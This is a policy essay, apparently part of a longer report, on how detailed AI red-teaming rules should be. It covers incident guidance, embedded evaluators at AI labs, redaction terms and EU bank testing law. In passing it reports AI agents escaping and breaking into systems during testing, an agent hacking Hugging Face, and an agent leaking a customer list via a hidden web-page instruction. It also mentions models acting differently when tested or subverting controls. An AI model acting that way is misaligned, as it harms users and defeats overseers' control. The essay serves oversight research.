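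CAISSI still develops some methods in the open. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much a model helps people at a task (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). A small developer can read that draft and object to it before NIST finishes it, which it couldn't do with the August framework.

In October the NSA also joined CAISSI and the cybersecurity agency CISA in publishing guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026). The voluntary document, labelled "version 1.0", sets out ten practices for preventing and handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions, a problem that had become urgent after the summer's escapes and break-ins during testing.

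Under the practices, companies should use both people and AI to red-team the controls on their agents before relying on them. AI should do this only where an action outside the agreed limits couldn't harm critical systems. The passage on red-teaming doesn't specify a number of attempts or a measure of success. The practices aren't a testing standard, and they don't describe how the NSA tests a model's hacking skills.

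The three agencies are more precise about what counts as an incident. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. An agent that emails out a customer list on its own initiative could count. If it does so because an attacker hid an instruction in a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it wouldn't count, even though the harm to customers is the same. Two companies that can establish the cause should therefore classify the same event the same way. They might still disagree about how serious it was, because each sets its own severity scale and the agencies have left incident severity scores to future work.

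## The debate over whether naming a method is enough

People disagree about how detailed red-teaming rules should be. Developers can't argue about the details of a classified test, but most of the rules described so far are public. Google and Microsoft have asked governments to leave the method largely to developers, while Anthropic has called for common standards. Some researchers think governments expect too much of red-teaming in any form. Since September 2026, much of the debate has been about who does the testing and what they can see and publish.

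### Leaving the method to developers

The companies' main argument is that AI changes faster than rules do, which is why Microsoft opposed fixed quotas in the EU's Code. Some people outside the industry partly agree. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024), written on behalf of the nonprofit Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warned that "rigid methods for model evaluation may quickly become obsolete".

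Events since then support the argument. In 2023 most red-teamers typed prompts into a chatbot. By mid-2026 companies were also measuring how often a web page with hidden instructions could take over an AI agent. If a 2023 law had required 500 typed prompts, it would not have led anyone to test web pages, and it would have taken up some of the time needed for those tests.

But a developer that chooses its own method can choose a weak one, and it has a commercial reason to. Firm A, which had ten employees red-team its chatbot for two days, could say this was the most suitable method for its product. A regulator whose rule only names red-teaming would have no basis for disagreeing. If Firm A then changed its method every year, outsiders couldn't tell whether it dropped the old one because it had stopped working or because it had started to produce embarrassing results.

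Ee and colleagues suggest fixing the outcome a test must measure and leaving the technique open. A standard might, for example, require developers to measure how much a model helps someone obtain a biological weapon, but let them choose how to draw out that ability. This would stop Firm A from testing only for rudeness, but the firm could still ask about pathogens once and report that the model knew little, because the measured ability depends on how hard the testers try. Ee and colleagues seem aware of this, since their proposal also includes some procedure: they want NIST to set minimum resources for outside testers, such as time, money and computing power.

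### Standardising the practice

Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) takes nearly the opposite view from Google's. Developers may use different techniques against the same threat, or use the same technique differently. Anthropic wrote that this makes it hard to objectively compare the safety of two systems.

Even two red-teaming results from Anthropic alone might not have been comparable. The company's post describes seven kinds of red-teaming that it had used or taken part in, from child-safety specialists testing its policies to crowdworkers deciding for themselves what to attack. National security experts sometimes tested the ordinary version of Claude and sometimes a non-commercial version with different safeguards. Most of the work was in English and from the perspective of people in the United States.

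Part of the problem is that people use one word for several activities. Ee and colleagues asked NIST to define and distinguish them, and offered a provisional list:

- stress testing by a company's own staff
- stress testing by outside experts
- large public events
- *adversary simulation*, in which skilled people pursue a malicious goal over a long period, with resources like those of a real attacker

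The effort can vary even within one of these types. OpenAI hired 50 outside experts who each spent 10 to 40 hours testing GPT-4, according to Ee and colleagues. That is 500 to 2,000 hours in total, spread over many subjects. Anthropic's biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours on a single subject. "Expert red-teaming over several months" would fairly describe both, but a reader given only that phrase would know very little about how thoroughly either company had tested for biological risks.

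Anthropic wanted governments to fund NIST to develop technical standards, and to set up a certification process for organisations that red-team to those standards. It also wanted companies to link their red-teaming results to clear conditions for releasing a model. Anthropic stood to gain from certification, since a start-up would probably find it harder to afford, but evidence from the government institutes' joint tests supports its complaint about comparisons.

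A more serious objection is that nobody yet knows what the standard should require. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. If every company had to use the same flawed benchmark, their scores would be consistent but still be weak evidence about the danger.

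This objection is much stronger for some risks than for others. Testers can check whether a hidden instruction made an agent send an email it shouldn't have sent, but they have no comparable way to check whether a model would turn against its developer next year. A government could standardise tests for the first kind of failure now and require only disclosure for the second. Cotra proposes that companies publish their evidence, which would also help researchers develop a standard later.

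Anthropic's account of how a test develops fits this timetable, because testers explore before they standardise. Specialists first describe a threat and probe the model in whatever way they like. As they learn what works, they start to repeat the same steps, and a language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations on the successful prompts. Anthropic said it had used this process for risks to national security and elections.

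### The case that red-teaming carries too much weight

Other critics raise problems that even a perfect standard would not fix. Feffer and colleagues directed their charge of "security theater" at companies and governments that present red-teaming as an answer to every risk. Majumdar and colleagues go further and argue that most AI red-teaming starts too late and is too narrow.

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to tell patients how urgently they need a doctor. A red team could attack the finished chatbot for six weeks and establish that it rarely gives dangerous advice. But writing prompts wouldn't reveal problems with how the hospital uses the chatbot. The hospital might plan to close its telephone line, which would hurt patients who can't type well, and the nurses might stop checking the chatbot's decisions after it performs well for a few months.

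Majumdar and colleagues would have the hospital start before choosing a product, by asking "is AI actually necessary to solve this problem". They divide a system's life into seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and want a red team to ask questions at each one. They say the team should include people from law, ethics and the relevant profession as well as engineers, and should also examine the company's incentives and procedures, because a failure may begin there.

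In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more concerned with who decides what counts as harm. For Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, they interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They argue that the public at such events can only evaluate systems that companies have already built, and has no direct part in shaping those still in development. They ask, "Is the public an object being secured, or a resource being used?" Their criticism applies to the online round of NIST's 2024 exercise, where members of the public could only look for flaws in finished applications.

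Majumdar and several of Singh's co-authors belong to the same organisation, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which partly explains why the two works reach similar conclusions. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be.

The broader exercise that Majumdar and colleagues propose is even harder to specify. They want a red team to ask, "What did we do, or not do, that could lead to failure". Two teams could spend a month on that question and produce reports with nothing in common. A company could also abuse the broader meaning of red-teaming. If discussing assumptions counts, Firm A could replace its two days of testing with an afternoon meeting.

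Majumdar and colleagues offer a partial answer by separating red-teaming of the whole system from red-teaming of the model. They think companies could structure and automate much of what is now called AI red-teaming. A rule could therefore specify the model tests closely. For the wider review, it could require a company to record who took part, what they objected to and what changed as a result. An official could check that record, although nobody could turn it into a score.

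### Deciding who tests and what they can publish

A government could also specify little about the method and focus on the testers. The argument for this became more urgent after the incidents of summer 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The events that led an OpenAI agent to hack Hugging Face began much earlier in development, so no test of a final version could have caught them.

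Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gives other reasons for giving outsiders access earlier. A model can do damage inside the company long before the public can use it. The danger also depends on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and nobody can examine those controls by sending prompts from outside. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

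In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started receiving this access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what it publishes. Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

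OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models). Apollo Research and Transluce have published their terms in some detail, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively.

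| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Some sensitive information | Confidential information, and anything learned only from talking to staff unless OpenAI confirms it | Non-public information, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses |
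| What the evaluators can say about the gaps | Whether the company made redactions and whether they mattered | How the redactions limit the conclusions | The same, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It isn't taking payment from OpenAI, which pays only for computing and provides equipment and office space. However, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. The full report, including the parts the public can't read, will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

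#### How much the redactions can hide

The right to redact may matter more than the lack of a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, shows the effect such terms can have, although it studied how much AI speeds up the company's own research and was not a red-team exercise. METR could share its broad conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers speed up.

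METR published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they still can't check the reasoning. This matters because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator might have read the same documents and reached a different conclusion.

#### Whether the evaluators are independent

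The newsletter writer SE Gyges had objected to the whole idea a month before the October terms came out. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has social ties to the people it evaluates. METR had itself disclosed those ties, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosts some employees of AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports a different complaint, that some evaluators have close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been interested in risks from AI.

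The best reply is that METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section on AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published that. The disagreement was fairly mild, though, and doesn't show what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop training a model. Gyges' strongest point is that Anthropic could end the arrangement, and the new terms don't seem to address that.

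#### A new name without a method

The instruction "embed independent evaluators" can be as vague as "red-team the model". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture still each expect to spend at least $1 billion on the work over five years. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR will set its own priorities when it searches for misbehaviour in a large training run. This is good for METR's independence, but another team with the same access could set different priorities and find different problems. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a similar point, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

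Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer make a specific claim about safety, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. This narrows the task without dictating the technique. One claim in the OpenAI pilot is that monitors could detect the reasoning of a model trying to subvert its developer's controls. If two teams tested that claim and disagreed, readers would at least know what they disagreed about. The proposal depends on developers making precise claims, and Cotra observes that companies aren't in the habit of doing so.

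### Does more detail make results more alike?

People who want a standard assume that teams with the same detailed instructions will get similar results. This seems largely right for fixed tests. When government institutes got different scores from the same model, they traced the gap to software differences that a fuller description could have prevented. There is little evidence about human red teams, because hardly anyone gives the same task to several teams.

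Ee and colleagues describe a RAND experiment in which 14 groups of three people planned biological attacks. Some groups had one of two language models, others had only the internet, and specialists judged the plans. The internet-only groups provided a baseline, which most red-team exercises lack. But each group had one of four scenarios and one of three kinds of access, which makes twelve combinations. Covering all twelve would have left only two groups to repeat any of them. If a group with a language model wrote a better plan than a group without one on the same scenario, the model might have helped, or the group might have had better planners.

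Researchers would need several teams for each combination to separate the two explanations. With four teams for each, RAND's design would need 48 groups, or 144 people, which is probably one reason such experiments are rare. Until someone runs one, it is reasonable to expect detail to help where it covers choices that teams make differently, such as the number of tries or the rule for counting a success. Detail about meetings and report headings will mostly make the paperwork more similar.

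### Does detail go out of date?

Some details become outdated much faster than others. A list of known attacks may be useless within months, because developers can train their models to resist everything on it, while a requirement to test the model both with and without its guardrails should last for years. The Chinese standard has both kinds of detail: its main pass mark stayed the same between the 2024 and 2025 texts, but companies are supposed to update their questions every month. The speed of change is therefore a good reason to keep lists of attacks out of a law, but a weak argument against required disclosures or a common way to count successes.

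Numbers can also go out of date. Suppose a rule from 2024 lets testers make 100 attempts at each goal, which seemed generous when people typed every prompt. An attack that works on average once in 2,000 independent attempts has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding within 100. An attacker whose AI agent makes 10,000 attempts overnight would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Results under the rule would still be comparable in 2026, but they would describe an attacker who was no longer the main danger. A regulator can deal with this by reviewing the number every year, as long as changing it doesn't require a new law.

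CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* reported, after a workshop in December 2024, that evaluation methods had not kept pace with changes in AI. Both sides of the debate can cite this finding. It suggests that any method written into a rule will soon need replacing, but methods had fallen behind even though developers were free to choose their own.

### Does a fixed test crowd out the search for new failures?

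Consistency between teams can limit what they discover. Suppose two teams attack the same chatbot in whatever way they like. One finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, with 5 in common. If the teams worked independently and every fault was equally easy to find, the second team's 15 faults are a fair sample of all the faults in the chatbot. The first team found a third of those 15, so its 20 faults should be about a third of the total, which makes the total about 60. The teams have found 30 different faults between them, so about 30 remain.

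If one team finds *a* faults, the other finds *b*, and *c* of them are found by both, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

Now suppose that both teams follow the same detailed script. They again find 20 and 15 faults, but this time they have 12 in common. The formula gives 20 × 15/12, or 25 faults, of which the teams have found 23. The chatbot may be less fully explored than this suggests, because the teams no longer worked independently. Both searched only where the script directed them, and neither would have found a fault elsewhere, so they agree more partly because they searched less widely.

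Real faults also differ in how easy they are to find. Two free teams will both tend to find the obvious ones, so even their estimate of 60 is probably too low.

A script limits exploration mainly by using up time. If a required set of questions took 120 of Firm A's 160 working hours, its staff would have 40 left for their own ideas. A regulator could prevent this by setting minimum hours for both scripted and open-ended testing, with scores from the scripted part and a list of new problems from the open-ended part. Successful attacks could be added to the next year's script, much as Anthropic described. The EU's Code already requires some open-ended testing but sets no minimum number of hours.

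### How EU financial law specified a red-team test

EU lawmakers faced the same choice before, when they wrote rules on cyberattacks against banks and other financial firms. Regulation 2022/2554, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, names a method called *threat-led penetration testing*, a red-team exercise in which testers copy the methods of real attackers who pose a threat to the firm. Article 26 requires firms that the authorities select, such as the largest banks, to carry out a test at least every three years, though an authority can ask for tests more or less often.

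Like the AI Act, the financial law names a method, defines it and requires its use. But the financial law also calls for a detailed technical standard, which the European Commission adopted as Delegated Regulation 2025/1190. That regulation came into force in July 2025.

If the authorities select a large bank for testing, the bank proposes which of its critical functions to test, such as payments, and the authorities have to approve the choice. An outside firm researches who is likely to attack the bank and how, then proposes scenarios. A small control team inside the bank picks at least three. The testers then attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks without the staff who defend those systems knowing about the test. If the testers get stuck, the control team can help them past the obstacle so they can test what lies behind it.

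After the attack phase, the testers have four weeks to write their report. They also go through the attack with the defenders, so that the defenders can see what they missed. Finally, the bank draws up a plan for repairs, and the authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules. Authorities in other EU countries can then accept the test without asking the bank to repeat it.

| Choice | What the financial rules fix | What they leave open |
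|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Research by an outside firm, and at least three scenarios | Which attackers and scenarios |
| Outside testers | A manager with five years' experience, at least two others with two years each, and five references | How skilled or inventive they are |
| Time | At least 12 weeks of active testing | How the testers divide it |
| Attacks | Live systems, in secret from the defenders | Techniques, tools and order |
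| Result | Reports, a plan for repairs and an attestation | Any success rate or pass mark |

These rules set strict requirements for preparation, people and time, but let the testers choose the attacks. Two teams that tested the same bank would probably get in by different routes, and the attestation would not mean that the bank was secure. But the bank could not do what Firm A did, because a two-day exercise by its own untrained staff would break several of the rules. The binding minimum of 12 weeks is about 60 working days, three times the 20 business days that the EU's Code for AI gives as an example for most evaluations, though the 12 weeks cover a whole exercise and not a single evaluation.

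The standard is too new to have gone out of date, but its design should help keep it current. Each test's scenarios come from new research, so they can include new kinds of attack without a change to the law. Lawmakers based the rules on TIBER-EU, a framework for red-teaming financial firms that the European Central Bank published in 2018, so testers had years of experience with the practice before it became a detailed legal duty. AI red-teaming has no single framework with a comparable record.

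### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The threat research is the hardest part to copy. Criminals have attacked banks for decades and left evidence of their methods. There are far fewer known cases of people using AI to plan a biological attack, so an outside firm would have to invent much of its scenario. For the risks Apollo Research studies, the attacker is the model itself, and researchers know even less about how it might behave.

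Success is also easier to recognise in a test of a bank. Testers can usually show that they reached the payment system, and the bank can confirm it from its records. An AI red team often needs a judge to decide whether an answer was harmful, and the institutes' joint tests showed how often judges disagree. The financial standard has no rules for such a judge because bank tests rarely require one.

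Repairs can also be harder to verify in an AI model than in a computer network. A bank that closes a hole in its network can check the fix by repeating the attack. Retraining a model may only make an attack less likely to work, so one failed repetition is weak evidence that the attack no longer works.

The timing would also be awkward, because a test every three years would miss many generations of AI models. If a developer released a new model every three months, 12 weeks of attacks would take up almost the whole interval and leave little time to write a report or fix faults. The developer could test its most important models fully and use a shorter exercise for minor updates, but somebody would have to decide which updates were minor. The EU's Code lets companies make a similar judgement about which models are "similarly safe or safer", and a company has an obvious incentive to put its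 new model in that group.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't send them away because it dislikes a report. METR and the four assessors at OpenAI have only the access the companies agreed to give them. The EU's AI Office has legal powers over developers. But while a financial authority approves the scope of a bank's test before it begins, Article 55 doesn't require the office to approve a company's threat scenarios in advance. The office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, and it would probably need many more to approve scenarios for every advanced model.
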